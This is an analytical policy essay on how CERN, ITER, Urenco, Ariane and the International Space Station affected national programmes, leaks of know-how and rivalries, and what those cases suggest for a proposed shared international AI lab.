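CERN's founding also led the Soviet Union to set up a competing shared lab. In 1955, Soviet scientists informally proposed taking part in CERN and were refused, which Hof and colleagues attribute to CERN's decision to admit no new members for at least two years. Soviet officials also distrusted the project. They believed the United States had arranged it and would exploit its results, and they doubted paying for equipment would guarantee them access in a crisis.

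In March 1956 eleven socialist countries founded the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR) at Dubna, north of Moscow. The Soviet Union paid 47% of the budget, China 20% and the smaller countries between 1% and 7% each, according to Silva Neto and Kojevnikov's *Socialist Internationalism and Science Diplomacy Across the Iron Curtain*.

JINR, at Dubna, probably added less to total spending than a new institute normally would. The institute's *History* records that its first two accelerators came from Soviet national laboratories. One had been running since 1949 and the other was already under construction. The Soviet Union had therefore committed much of the money before CERN opened, and founding JINR mainly changed who could use the machines.

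The Soviet Union's next accelerator is stronger evidence against displacement. In March 1958, two years after Dubna's founding, the Communist Party leadership approved a much more powerful machine near Serpukhov. The Soviet Union dominated Dubna and could have built it there, but chose to keep its best accelerator under purely national control. When the Serpukhov machine took the energy record in 1967, Dubna's physicists went there to work at the highest energies.

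Shared and national labs kept overtaking each other for two decades:

| Accelerator | Type of lab | Energy | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubna | Shared, Soviet-led | 10 GeV | 1957 |
| CERN, first large machine | Shared | 28 GeV | 1959 |
| Brookhaven | National, US | 33 GeV | 1960 |
| Serpukhov | National, Soviet | 76 GeV | 1967 |
| Fermilab | National, US | 200 GeV | 1972 |
| CERN, second large machine | Shared | 300 GeV planned | 1976 |

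The two superpowers would have competed without CERN, so the table can't show that CERN sped them up. But it also gives no sign that the two shared labs, CERN and Dubna, slowed them down. The labs gave the Americans another reason to build a new national accelerator. In 1962 the US Atomic Energy Commission argued that having one would allow formal arrangements with both labs. A country with nothing to offer would have been a weak partner, so the prospect of cooperation supported the case for national spending.

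CERN and its Soviet rival at Serpukhov cooperated a great deal. Under a 1967 agreement, CERN supplied Serpukhov with equipment for extracting and sorting its particle beams, and European physicists gained access to the accelerator there, then the world's most powerful. CERN's membership rules, its civilian status and Switzerland's leniency on export controls made this easier, although the United States blocked the export of a laser. The shared lab thus made a rival national lab more productive. The terms depended on which lab was ahead. CERN made financial concessions while Serpukhov had the most powerful accelerator, but by 1974, with its own 300 GeV machine on the way, CERN wanted the Soviets to contribute money and equipment.

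### The American response

Hof and colleagues describe an "American jealousy" of CERN, meaning a fear of losing leadership as much as envy of CERN's results. In 1970 Philip Handler of the US National Academy of Sciences pursued a joint study with the Soviet Union on future accelerators. He left Europe out, partly to counter CERN's plans, but the Soviet Academy rejected a working group limited to the two countries. Robert Wilson, Fermilab's director, made a more generous proposal in 1974, to merge Fermilab, CERN and Serpukhov into one institute with a common council. Physicists discussed a world accelerator for years, but governments cared more about national advantage and never built it.

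The rivalry peaked over the W and Z particles, which carry the weak nuclear force. American physicists had expected to find the W themselves, but CERN found both, and a New York Times headline read "Europe 3, U.S. Not Even Z-Zero", according to Physics World. An expert panel advising the US government then voted unanimously for a far larger collider and by 10 to 7 to abandon Isabelle, a collider already planned at Brookhaven, according to Physics Today's *Panel says* (1983). CERN's success had helped to end one national project, but the Americans wanted to put the money and effort into a bigger one.

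That project became the Superconducting Super Collider (SSC), with a planned 54-mile tunnel under Texas. American researchers lobbied for it in what Physics Today called "somewhat nationalistic terms". The United States would probably have wanted a more powerful machine eventually even without CERN, since physicists on every continent did. But the loss of the US lead gave supporters an argument beyond the scientific one.

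An international project might have avoided this. Europhysics News (1994) reports that in 1982 every G7 government except the US favoured a coordinated world programme for large facilities. The US administration insisted on a national project because it doubted that the president would approve anything else. It later asked other countries for money but never received it. National pride had helped the SSC win approval in the US, but it gave other countries little reason to help pay for the project.

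Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider (SSC) in 1993, during a period of budget cuts, after the project had spent $2 billion and hired about 2,000 people, according to WVIA (2008). American physicists then joined the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), CERN's next big accelerator. By 2014, according to Quigg, 1,765 scientists from 112 American institutes were taking part in CERN's work, more than from any other country with observer status. CERN eventually absorbed much of the American effort, but only after a decade of competition and because Congress stopped funding the SSC.

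CERN's effect on talent was similarly mixed. Better facilities at home gave European physicists a reason to stay, as the founders wanted. Those physicists then made Europe a stronger competitor, and the United States responded with the largest accelerator project it had ever attempted. A lab that brings AI researchers back from California could provoke a similar response if it uses them to challenge American companies.

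### Why AI would be harder

The British closures depended on one council paying for both CERN and the national accelerators, so more money for one left less for the other. No government has that control over funding for frontier AI. Google pays for its models out of its own revenue and would not spend less on them if Germany joined a shared lab. A shared lab is most likely to take money from universities, public supercomputers and subsidised national companies, few of which lead frontier AI development. EFAI, for example, will draw its computing time from members' public machines.

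Governments would also lose more by closing an AI lab. When Britain shut NINA, it lost a research instrument but no customers, whereas a frontier lab can bring in billions in revenue. A frontier lab's models also have military uses. CERN could renounce military work fairly easily because no country needed discoveries like the W particle for its defence. A shared AI lab could adopt the same rule, but a model that finds software faults for repair can also find them for an attack. Abecassis and colleagues count stronger militaries among the benefits of their partnership, so the partnership's members might not want the rule. A government that did accept it would have a good reason to keep a national lab for defence.

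CERN's duty to publish would be equally awkward for a joint AI lab. Abecassis and colleagues point out that frontier developers rely mainly on trade secrets instead of patents, and they want any agreement to cover industrial secrets that members develop together. Publishing everything, as CERN must, would give the joint lab's methods to larger labs, but secrecy would put off researchers who want to leave secretive companies.

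Finally, CERN was slow by the standards of AI. Its convention took effect nearly five years after de Broglie's proposal, and its first large accelerator started running another five years later. Britain took more than six years to close NINA after deciding to pay for the 300 GeV machine. If a joint AI lab displaced national labs that slowly, it would be too late to affect a race in which leads last for months.

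CERN's steady funding would be less valuable in AI for the same reason. If training costs keep growing 2.4-fold a year, as Abecassis and colleagues project, a constant budget that pays for one leading run today will cover only about 7% of a leading run three years from now. CERN's 2014 budget, about $1.2 billion, would cover less than half of the leading run projected for 2027. Members of a shared AI lab would have to agree on large increases every year. Majority voting binds reluctant governments at CERN, but in an AI lab it might lead them to leave.

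### Could a shared lab call researchers home?

A bridge-power lab could take resources from American and Chinese labs mainly by recruiting their researchers, since funding it from its members' budgets would displace little frontier work. Abecassis and colleagues report that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or currently work in countries other than the United States and China. They think a group of bridge powers might "call home" a large proportion of leading researchers, perhaps a majority, by offering high salaries, good facilities and an ethical mission.

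The count comes from Google Scholar, a search engine for academic work where researchers label their own profiles. Abecassis and colleagues took the 100 most-cited people with the label "machine learning" on 25 October 2025 and looked up their biographies. A researcher counted towards the 87 if they either worked at an institution outside the two countries or came from a third country.

Because either condition is enough, the figure includes people in very different positions. Suppose that 35 of the 87 already work in bridge powers and the other 52 are immigrants in the United States. Hiring the 35 would draw staff from universities and companies in the members' own countries, not from American labs. Only the 52 could weaken American competitors by moving, and some of them have probably spent most of their careers in the United States and have homes and families there. Abecassis and colleagues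 do not give the actual split, which matters more for displacement than the total.

"Outside the United States and China" is also a wider category than "bridge power". A researcher from Iran or Russia counts towards the 87, but moving to a lab in France would not be a return home for them. They may not want to live in Paris, or may find it hard to get a security clearance there.

Citations are a weak guide to who can build a frontier model in 2026. They build up over decades, so older researchers tend to have more of them, as do people who developed widely used methods. An engineer who knows how to keep 100,000 chips working on one training run may have published very little, especially at a company that keeps its methods secret. The count also leaves out people who don't have a Google Scholar profile or who label it "deep learning" instead. And a list of 100 famous names gives little information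 about the much larger teams that a frontier lab needs.

Abecassis and colleagues are more convincing when they argue that a lab needs a critical mass of leading researchers. They cite Meta, which appeared to be struggling in late 2025 despite its abundant data and computing power. By September 2026, Meta was third in the Artificial Analysis ranking. It may have found the researchers it lacked, or it may have needed them less than observers thought. Either way, a lab's position can change within a year, which is encouraging for a newcomer with funding comparable to Meta's.

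Pay would be a bigger obstacle than it was for CERN, whose main competitors for physicists were universities and other public laboratories. Companies can offer AI researchers equity or a share of profits, which a non-profit lab cannot match. If leading researchers cost €2 million each per year, 100 of them would use up EFAI's entire budget of roughly €200 million, but only about 2% of the €10–12 billion a year that CFG wants for its European lab. A lab of that size could afford to compete for talent, but it would also be the most likely to make Google and OpenAI raise their offers.

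Some researchers would accept less money for work they believed in, as Abecassis and colleagues expect. The lab could start to find out in its first year whether enough of them would do so, by recording where each recruit had worked, which other offers they had turned down and whether their old employer had filled the post. If most recruits came from local universities, the lab would be adding to frontier work. If most came from frontier labs that struggled to replace them, and worked mainly on safety at the new lab, the supporters' claim would look much stronger.

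## What members carry home: ITER and uranium enrichment

Critics object that a shared lab would strengthen the national labs around it. Capability can leave a shared lab through four channels:

- returning staff, who remember which methods worked and which failed;
- shared intellectual property, which members have a legal right to use at home;
- contracts, through which a member's companies learn to make things they could not make before;
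- theft, by outside spies or by staff who take more than the rules allow.

The first three are lawful, and governments often join a shared project to benefit from them. All three have operated for years at ITER, a fusion reactor under construction in southern France. Urenco, a British-Dutch-German company that enriches uranium, suffered one of the most damaging thefts of nuclear technology.

### What ITER's members get

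Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, as the sun does. ITER is a tokamak, a doughnut-shaped vessel in which magnets hold extremely hot gas away from the walls. It should produce 500 megawatts of heat from 50 megawatts of heating power, but it will generate no electricity.

China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea, the United States and Euratom, the EU's nuclear energy body, signed the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2006). Euratom pays about 45% of the construction cost, and the other six pay about 9% each.

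ITER's members contribute mostly parts instead of cash. Each has a domestic agency that orders components, usually from its own companies, and ships them to France. ITER split the nine steel sectors of the reactor vessel between Europe and South Korea, which took over two of Europe's original seven in 2016, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026). A single buyer might have ordered all nine from one factory. Dividing the work makes the parts harder to fit together, but it gives more countries experience with components that a fusion power plant would also need.

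The agreement also gives every member a right to the resulting know-how. A member that invents something while doing ITER work must grant the others a free and irrevocable licence to use it in publicly funded fusion research. It must also offer them commercial licences on terms at least as good as those it offers anyone else. Companies from other countries can get licences only under rules that all the members accept.

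Companies have more protection for trade secrets they bring to the project. ITER may use those secrets to build and repair the reactor, but other members can expect only that the owner will do its best to sell them a licence or the finished part.

Staff appointments last up to five years, so ITER staff regularly return home. ITER considers each member's contribution when it distributes posts, and members can also lend it staff or send visiting researchers. A member that withdraws still owes its share of the construction cost but keeps its licences. Russia remains a member despite EU sanctions, and Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) describes a dilemma in Brussels over relying on Russian expertise and technology.

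### Costs and delays

Construction began in 2010, and ITER was originally due to heat its first gas in 2018. The ITER Council, on which all members sit, moved that date to 2025. In 2024 ITER's managers dropped the brief first test and proposed starting later with a more complete machine:

| Milestone | 2016 plan | 2024 plan |
|---|---|---|
| First operation | 2025 | 2034 |
| Full magnetic energy | 2033 | 2036 |
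| First use of deuterium and tritium, the fuel planned for most power plants | 2035 | 2039 |
| End of the project | 2042 | 2059 |

The first three rows come from ITER (2024), which blamed the pandemic, faulty components that needed repair, and optimistic planning. The last row comes from EU auditors, as reported in Science|Business' *Changes in the scope and milestones for ITER have increased legal, technical*. The ITER agreement took effect in 2007 for 35 years, and the Council can extend it by no more than ten, so running ITER until 2059 would seem to require all seven members to ratify an amendment.

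Europe's costs have also overrun by billions of euros. An earlier recalculation put its share of construction at €12 billion in 2008 prices, €5.4 billion more than EU governments had approved in 2010, according to Agence Europe's *ITER nuclear fusion project could suffer further delays and cost overruns*. In October 2025 the auditors estimated Europe's total contribution at €25.8 billion, up €4.2 billion, according to Feore's *Brussels bets on fusion power in race for potential €2 trillion global* (2026). The two totals are not directly comparable because of inflation.

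ITER has not announced another delay since 2024, and its Council was still using that year's schedule in June 2026, according to ITER (2026). In July, workers installed the sixth of the reactor core's nine modules almost six months early. They added the seventh in late November and plan to install the last two by the second quarter of 2027, according to Xinhua's *세계 최대 '인공태양' 건설 '착착'...내년 2분기 토카막 모듈 설치 완료 예정* (2026). They must then join the modules together, so the early installation may not bring the 2034 start forward.

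### Members kept their own programmes

The clearest example of ITER displacing national work comes from the United States. In 2012 the Obama administration proposed closing Alcator C-Mod, a tokamak at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), while raising annual spending on ITER from $105 million to $150 million. Congress kept C-Mod open for a few more years, and the tokamak set a record for plasma pressure on its last day of operation in September 2016.

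Two years later, researchers from MIT founded Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS). In a company blog post, *How the Alcator C-Mod tokamak blazed the CFS trail to fusion power*, Graziano (2026) credits C-Mod with helping to set the company's direction. ITER had helped displace a national machine, and some of the expertise behind that machine went into a private competitor. CFS has raised $4 billion, which it says is about 30% of all the capital the fusion industry has raised (World Nuclear News, *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion*, 2026). That would put the industry's total at roughly $13 billion.

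In Japan, ITER led to more national work. After Japan lost the contest to host the reactor, Europe agreed to help pay for fusion facilities in Japan as compensation. One of them, the JT-60SA tokamak, produced its first plasma in October 2023. South Korea has run its own tokamak, KSTAR, since 2008. In 2024 its operators reported holding plasma at 100 million degrees for 48 seconds and were aiming for 300 seconds by the end of 2026.

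China debated whether to join ITER. Some members of its scientific academies wrote to the leadership, "What can elementary school students learn by going to college?" One supporter of joining pushed the government to give domestic fusion research as much money as it gave ITER, according to Caixin Global's *In Depth* (2020). If the government had added that much because of ITER, China's displacement rate would have been −100%, since each yuan for ITER would have led to another yuan of spending at home.

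Europe is also expanding its own efforts. France's research minister announced a ten-year national fusion strategy while visiting the ITER site (World Nuclear News, *France launches roadmap for fusion energy development*, 2026). On 2 December the European Commission published plans to help companies build commercial fusion plants. Britain, which took part in ITER through the EU, decided in 2023 not to rejoin and to put up to £650 million into its own programme.

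ITER's members closed or shrank some of their own fusion machines, but none gave up its national programme. Most see ITER as a step toward a power plant at home, so slowing their own research would have made ITER less useful to them.

### What ITER taught China

China's gains are the best documented, and came through several channels. In 2013 the EU outsourced one of ITER's largest magnet coils to the Institute of Plasma Physics (ASIPP) in Hefei. ASIPP took six years to finish the coil, which is about 10 metres across and weighs 400 tonnes, according to China Daily's *China participates in global cooperation for unlimited, clean fusion energy* (2019). Europe's contract gave a Chinese institute experience that China could use in its own reactors. ASIPP also made ITER's magnet feeders, which Xinhua calls the most complex of China's contributions.

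China has learned about assembly as well. A Chinese-led consortium installed ITER's second core module about six weeks early, according to ITER (2025). More than 100 Chinese scientists went to France to work on the project, and a Chinese official says the country is now "at the forefront of the world in many fields", including superconducting magnets (Nuclear Engineering International, *China ships last batch of magnet supporting products to ITER*). Duan Xuru, a senior Chinese fusion expert, said that taking part had greatly improved China's research (Global Times, *International cooperation boosts China's competitiveness in controlled nuclear fusion*, 2024).

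Both men have reasons to present the investment as a success. China was also more experienced than the letter suggested, since ASIPP opened its own superconducting tokamak in 2006, before the ITER agreement took effect. The EU presumably chose the institute because it could already do difficult work. ITER probably sped up a programme that was growing anyway, but nobody can say by how many years.

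That programme now includes BEST, a tokamak that ASIPP helped design. It is being built in Hefei, where the institute made the ITER coil. Assembly was more than half complete in October, according to Global Times' *China's 'artificial sun' hits new milestone with research campus delivered for use* (2026).

European companies have gained from ITER too. Fusion for Energy, which manages Europe's contribution, has signed more than 1,400 contracts worth over €7 billion since 2007. According to *F4E Highlights 2025* (Fusion for Energy, 2026), the organisation plans to use the resulting expertise to support demonstration power plants.

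### Has ITER been overtaken?

On present plans, two machines that began years after ITER will finish well before it:

| Machine | Run by | State in late 2026 | Plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITER | Seven members | Seven of nine core modules installed | First research in 2034, deuterium-tritium fuel in 2039 |
| BEST | China | More than half assembled | Complete by the end of 2027, electricity around 2030 |
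| SPARC | CFS | Final assembly | Prepare for a power plant in the early 2030s |

BEST's dates come from 财联社's *人造太阳”建设，有新进展* (2026), a Chinese report citing state television. They may be optimistic, as World Nuclear News' *World's largest toroidal field coil box delivered* describes the plans for deuterium-tritium operation as under review. CFS once hoped to run SPARC in 2025, so its current schedule could slip too. ITER also has a much higher power target, 500 megawatts compared with 50–100 for SPARC. But if either rival runs even roughly on schedule, some of the questions that members founded ITER to answer will be answered elsewhere first.

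Even a slow shared project can help its competitors. SPARC's designers used formulas for plasma behaviour that physicists had worked out for ITER. According to Nuclear Engineering International, ITER has since made its simulation software open source and planned a public design handbook. Its Council also welcomes sharing knowledge with private companies. This makes sense if the goal is to get fusion power as soon as possible, but a shared AI lab that did the same would alarm people who want AI to advance more slowly.

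### How Urenco lost its designs

Enriched uranium can fuel a power station or, if enriched further, be used in a bomb. In the 1960s, Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany were each developing gas centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. They agreed in the Treaty of Almelo (1970) to combine their work for peaceful purposes, and set up Urenco the following year. A committee of the three governments oversees security and must agree before the technology goes to another country.

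Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had studied in Europe, joined a Dutch engineering company in 1972. The company was a subcontractor to Urenco's Dutch partner, and Khan never worked directly for Urenco. After India tested a nuclear device in May 1974, he wrote to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, to offer his help. That autumn he spent 16 days at the enrichment plant in Almelo, translating secret German centrifuge documents into Dutch.

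A colleague, Frits Veerman, grew suspicious and warned the company. The Dutch authorities had Khan moved away from centrifuge work in October 1975, but he left for Pakistan that December and did not return. He took copied designs and a list of the companies that supplied parts.

Khan therefore combined the drawings he had stolen, which would have been much less useful on their own, with his memory of what he had seen. He also knew which of Urenco's suppliers had learned to make difficult components. Some of those suppliers were willing to sell to Pakistan too, including a Dutch company that supplied thousands of special steel tubes.

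Cooperation made the theft easier. The German documents needed translating because engineers in two countries were working together, so a man whom only the Dutch had vetted was able to read German secrets. With separate national programmes, he might have stolen the Dutch design but would probably not have seen the German one.

Pakistan enriched its first uranium in 1978 and tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. A Dutch court sentenced Khan to four years in prison in his absence in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the conviction because he had not properly received the summons. By then he had Pakistan's protection. His network later supplied centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea before he confessed on television in 2004.

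In the late 1980s, German engineers who had worked for a Urenco contractor also leaked centrifuge designs, selling them to Iraq. In both leaks the weak point was a contractor, while the treaty's rules mostly concerned governments.

### Selling the machines without the know-how

Urenco's later contracts let others use its centrifuges without learning how to make them. Its plant in New Mexico, which opened in 2010, enriches uranium with machines made in Europe. American staff can operate the plant but have no access to the centrifuge technology, an arrangement known as a "black box". A French company owns half of the joint venture that makes the centrifuges, but it too buys the machines for its own plant as black boxes.

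These terms have let two nuclear-armed countries use Urenco's technology without getting the designs. But the countries depend on foreign suppliers for new machines, and the treaties don't let them use the technology for military purposes. The US government has therefore paid an American company, Centrus, to develop a national centrifuge, partly to meet defence needs. The black box gave the US a reason to keep a national programme, even though it stopped Urenco's knowledge from reaching that programme.

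A determined customer may still learn something from the machines. China bought Russian centrifuges under similar restrictions in the 1990s and later deployed its own. Outsiders don't know how much it learned from the Russian ones.

### What could leave a shared AI lab

A shared AI lab would have at least three things worth taking, each needing a different defence: model weights, training methods, and its staff's memory of what worked.

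Weights are the easiest to use and probably the easiest to guard. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. A thief could copy it in just over two hours over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. If the lab limited outgoing data to one megabit per second, copying it would take about 93 days, which would give guards much longer to notice.

A research lab could easily keep to the limit, but a lab that also answered its members' queries would find it harder. One megabit a second is 125,000 bytes a second, enough to send answers to about 400 people at once if each receives 300 bytes of text a second. A lab with millions of users would need far more capacity, and a thief could hide stolen data in the extra traffic. The lab could reduce this risk by keeping its newest models on a separate network and serving the public with older ones.

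The lab could also copy Urenco and offer its models as black boxes. Members would send questions to central computers and receive answers without holding the weights. This would make it hard for a member to build its own version, but it would not stop leaks completely, because a national lab could train its own model on the answers. Whoever hosted the computers could also cut the other members off.

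Training methods are harder to protect because a researcher may be able to explain the important part in a conversation. Sometimes a rival needs only to know that something is possible. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasoned at length before answering, but kept its method secret. Four months later DeepSeek released a broadly comparable model and described how it had trained it. DeepSeek may already have been working on the idea before o1 came out, but its release shows that keeping a method secret may keep a lab ahead for only a few months.

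Returning staff could pass on even more. A researcher who knows that an expensive experiment failed can save a national lab from repeating it, and searching staff as they leave would not detect that knowledge. If the failed experiment was a training run costing $1.1 billion, which Abecassis and colleagues project for the most expensive run of 2026, avoiding a repeat would save the national lab more than EFAI's whole initial budget.

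Returning staff should also spread knowledge faster in AI than in fusion. A Chinese engineer who comes home from ITER may need a factory and several years to build what they learned to make. An AI researcher who returns to Google can try an idea the next day, because the chips are already running. Knowledge of AI methods becomes outdated sooner, so the main danger is from people who have just left the shared lab. If they took a year of paid leave before joining a national lab, much of what they know would be less useful by the time they started.

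Contracts matter most if national labs do the work themselves. Forethought's Intelsat for AGI would hire companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, whose staff would learn the project's methods on the job. ITER's rules offer a partial model. Under them, each company could protect the secrets it brought, but all members would have access to whatever it invented for the project. Telling the two apart would be harder in AI than at ITER, where drawings and test records help show who designed a magnet. Two AI teams can reach the same training method independently, and a company that wanted to keep a new idea could say it had the idea before it joined.

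A rule limiting members to peaceful uses would be equally hard to apply. ITER's agreement contains such a rule but exempts technology that members develop independently. It would be very difficult to catch an AI researcher who uses a method at the shared lab and then reinvents it for a defence ministry.

### Keeping secrets in a multinational lab

Wide membership increases the risk of theft because more people have access. Suppose that each person who can reach the weights has a 1-in-1,000 chance of leaking them in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is:

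1 − 0.999ⁿ

This is about 10% a year for 100 people and about 63% for 1,000. Nobody knows the true rate, and it would vary greatly from person to person, but the calculation shows why giving fewer people access can matter more than vetting them slightly better.

Insiders can steal from national labs too. In 2024, US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with copying hundreds of confidential files about the company's AI chips and computing systems while secretly working with Chinese companies. According to the indictment, he avoided detection partly by pasting the information into a note-taking app on his work laptop and turning the notes into new files. A shared lab would face the same methods from staff whose own governments might be encouraging them.

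Khan's case suggests three precautions. All members should vet staff to the same standard, because otherwise the lab will be only as secure as its least careful member government. The standard should cover contractors, translators and maintenance workers as well as researchers. The lab should also limit each person to the information their job requires, as Brundage's proposed internal barriers would, so that someone lent to it for 16 days, as Khan was, cannot see a complete design.

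These precautions would add to the secrecy that puts off some recruits. They would also slow safety research, because scientists often find new ideas by talking to people outside their own project. CIGI's plan to confine very high-risk AI to a joint lab depends even more on these precautions, because the lab would do little to contain that AI if its staff could rebuild it elsewhere.

### Would leaks calm the race?

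Some leaks might reduce racing if they help a hostile laggard catch up and stop gambling, as in the model by Stafford and colleagues. Goldstein and Salib want two rivals to arrange similar sharing deliberately.

Whether a leak narrows the gap between labs depends on what leaks. Suppose the leading national lab has 100 units of computing power and a lagging lab has 40. If both obtain a method that halves the computing power needed for training, they can do work that would previously have taken 200 and 80 units. The ratio stays the same, the absolute gap doubles from 60 to 120, and both labs move faster. If the lagging lab instead obtains the weights of the leader's best model, it immediately has an equally good model, though it can still run fewer copies.

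Staff and shared intellectual property, the lawful channels, mostly carry methods, so they are more likely to speed everyone up than to narrow the gaps between them. The exception is when the leader already knows the methods. A joint lab several months behind OpenAI would have little to teach OpenAI, but Mistral might learn a lot from it. The gap would then narrow only because the laggard sped up, and the leader might respond by taking more risk.

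Leaked technology also usually spreads beyond the places where it would do the most good. Stolen designs helped Pakistan catch up with India, and the fear of nuclear war may have kept later conflicts between them limited. But the two countries still fought at Kargil in 1999, and both have since expanded their arsenals. The designs also spread to three countries outside that rivalry. Stolen model weights could spread further and faster, because each new owner can easily copy them.

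Members who want to narrow the gap between them would therefore do better to share a finished model deliberately than to tolerate leaks. They could test the model first, decide who receives it, and keep the methods for building the next one inside the lab for as long as they can.

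## Shared space programmes: new competitors and lasting cooperation

The critics' simplest prediction is that a shared lab will become one more competitor, and a shared rocket programme did become one. A group of European governments developed the rocket together, and within six years of its first flight it had won about half of the market for launching international communications satellites. The International Space Station instead merged the plans of two rivals. Intelsat, which ran communications satellites for its member countries, let them set up competing systems as long as they consulted it first.

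### Why Europe built its own rocket

In 1964 European governments set up one joint organisation for space science and another, ELDO, for rockets. ELDO did badly. Each government was responsible for its own part of the rocket, and nobody was fully in charge of the whole. *The international trade in launch services* (van Fenema, 1999) reports that the estimated cost rose from $210 million to $626 million as the plans grew, and that test launches failed in 1969, 1970 and 1971. Britain lost interest as early as 1968, because American rockets were available at a reasonable price.

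The US attached conditions to the use of its rockets, however. It had led the founding of Intelsat in 1964 to run a single worldwide satellite system, and it didn't want its allies to set up competing systems. "No nation can establish a regional system without launch services," American officials wrote in a memo now at the National Archives. The memo recommended launching foreign communications satellites only if their use fitted Intelsat's objectives.

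France and West Germany ran into this policy with Symphonie, a pair of communications satellites they were building together. According to the CIA's *The Symphonie Communications Satellite Program*, they had technological, economic and political motives, but mainly wanted to strengthen European aerospace against American competition.

The American position hardened while Intelsat's members negotiated a permanent agreement. At first the US would have treated a separate system as acceptable unless two thirds of the members voted against it. By 1971 it wanted two thirds to vote in favour. With all 77 members voting, opponents would have needed 52 votes to block a system under the first rule but only 26 under the second.

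In October 1972 the Nixon administration promised to launch international communications satellites that Intelsat had recommended, and left countries with other plans to find another launcher. France and West Germany asked the United States to launch their Symphonie satellites anyway, and in June 1974 they accepted terms that treated the project as an experiment. The Soviet Union could have launched the satellites, but not in time. NASA launched them from Florida in December 1974 and August 1975 under a contract that ruled out commercial use, according to Inventing Europe's *The unfinished Symphonie*.

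European ministers agreed in December 1972 to build Ariane, before the US set its final terms for launching Symphonie, so those terms can't have caused the decision. But the ministers already knew the American policy and had spent years arguing about it. The US didn't create the ambition for a European rocket either, since European governments had wanted one since founding ELDO. The American conditions mainly weakened the argument that Europe could save money by relying on American launches.

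### ESA and the national agencies

The ministers also agreed to merge the two older organisations into what became the European Space Agency (ESA). ESA works alongside national agencies and gave the management of Ariane to one of them, France's CNES. France paid 62.5% of Ariane's development cost, West Germany paid about 20%, and seven smaller countries paid between 0.5% and 5% each.

Ariane therefore had the single manager that ELDO had lacked. Ariane also displaced some national work, since France stopped flying its small Diamant rocket in 1975. But CNES got to develop a much larger rocket and kept its launch base in French Guiana, so the French programme became stronger overall.

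ESA's members get much of their money back through a rule called geographic return. Companies in each country should receive contracts roughly in proportion to what their government pays. ESA tracks this with a ratio:

return coefficient = country's share of contracts ÷ country's share of payments

If Belgium pays 5% of the cost of a programme and Belgian companies get 4% of the contracts, its coefficient is 0.8, and ESA should try to direct more work to Belgium. ESA gives advanced technology more weight than routine work, so it can't easily make up a member's share with contracts for construction or catering.

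Geographic return helps governments agree on a budget, but makes it harder for ESA to choose the cheapest supplier. It also limits displacement, because each government's payment supports companies at home. Intelsat, by contrast, favoured members' companies only if their price and quality were competitive. American companies won most of the early work. France and its allies complained that too few contracts went to other countries, and this gave them another reason to want their own satellites.

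### Ariane wins half the market

Ariane first flew in December 1979. Its backers set up a company, Arianespace, to sell launches. It had 10 firm contracts by the end of 1981, 30 by the end of 1984 and 58 by the end of 1986. The market was small, worth about $500 million in 1985 according to an analysis published by the Nautilus Institute (2012), but NASA had dominated it through the 1970s.

NASA responded by keeping its prices low. In 1985 it asked to charge $70.4 million for a space shuttle flight because it was losing customers to Arianespace. The US Department of Transportation wanted $129 million, so that private American rocket companies could compete. President Reagan settled on $74 million. Congressional budget experts put the full cost of a flight at $150 million if the shuttle flew 24 times a year, or $186 million if it flew 18 times. The shuttle never flew more than nine times in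 a year, so the true cost was probably higher still. Even on the lowest estimate, American taxpayers would lose $76 million on each flight NASA sold at this price.

Transpace Carriers, an American company that hoped to take over NASA's Delta rocket and sell launches on it, struggled to find customers and blamed Europe. In May 1984 it asked the US government to retaliate against ESA's members. It said that Arianespace charged those members 25% to 33% more than foreign customers, so that European governments were in effect subsidising exports. It also said that CNES supplied the launch site and staff too cheaply.

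Reagan rejected the complaint in July 1985, concluding that European practice was not different enough from American practice to count as unfair. His trade officials found that Arianespace was not recovering its full costs, which the company disputed. But they also found that the US gave its own launch companies cheap access to government sites and reserved almost all government satellites for American rockets.

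Ariane's success gave satellite owners a second supplier and cheaper launches, though taxpayers on both sides of the Atlantic paid part of the cost. Small American rocket companies had trouble competing, at least as much because of NASA's subsidised shuttle as because of Ariane.

Competition's effect on launch safety is harder to judge. The shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that NASA's attempt to reach 24 flights a year had squeezed training schedules and left the programme short of spare parts. Ariane gave NASA a reason to fill those flights cheaply, but in 1977, before Ariane existed, NASA had already based its prices on an even busier schedule of 572 flights between 1980 and 1991. The pressure came mostly from NASA's need to justify the shuttle, though Ariane may have added a little.

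The US government then stopped NASA from competing with private companies for commercial customers, and American manufacturers entered the market. Ariane remained a leading competitor for decades but eventually lost ground to SpaceX. After the Ariane 5 rocket retired in July 2023, its successor was not ready for another year, and Europe had to launch some of its navigation satellites on SpaceX rockets.

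Europe and the US still quarrel over space. In September 2026 SpaceX, Blue Origin and other American companies pulled out of a European space summit in Paris after the White House intervened, according to SatNews' *U.S. Commercial Launch and Satellite Operators Withdraw from European Space Summit* (2026).

### Russia joins the space station

In the early 1990s the US and Russia each had plans for a new space station but not enough money. The American project, Freedom, survived in the House of Representatives by a single vote in June 1993. Russia hoped to replace Mir, which had been in orbit since 1986, with Mir-2. Later that year the Clinton administration invited Russia to join a combined project with Europe, Japan and Canada, which became the International Space Station (ISS).

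Russia had more experience than any other country in keeping people in orbit for months, and American officials expected its hardware to save time and money. They also feared that unemployed Russian engineers would sell their skills to countries that wanted missiles. NASA agreed to pay Russia about $400 million for early joint work, which helped keep some of those engineers employed at home, though nobody knows how many would otherwise have left. Supporters of a shared AI lab similarly hope it will draw researchers away from dangerous work.

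In the contest models, this was a merger, because two planned stations became one. The partners launched its first part in November 1998. Displacement was unusually high because neither country could easily afford to go ahead alone, whereas America's leading AI companies can.

Each partner then came to depend on the other. The station relied mainly on Russian engines to stay in orbit and on American solar panels for much of its electricity. From 2011, when the US retired the shuttle, until SpaceX began carrying astronauts in 2020, Russia's Soyuz was the only way to get a crew there.

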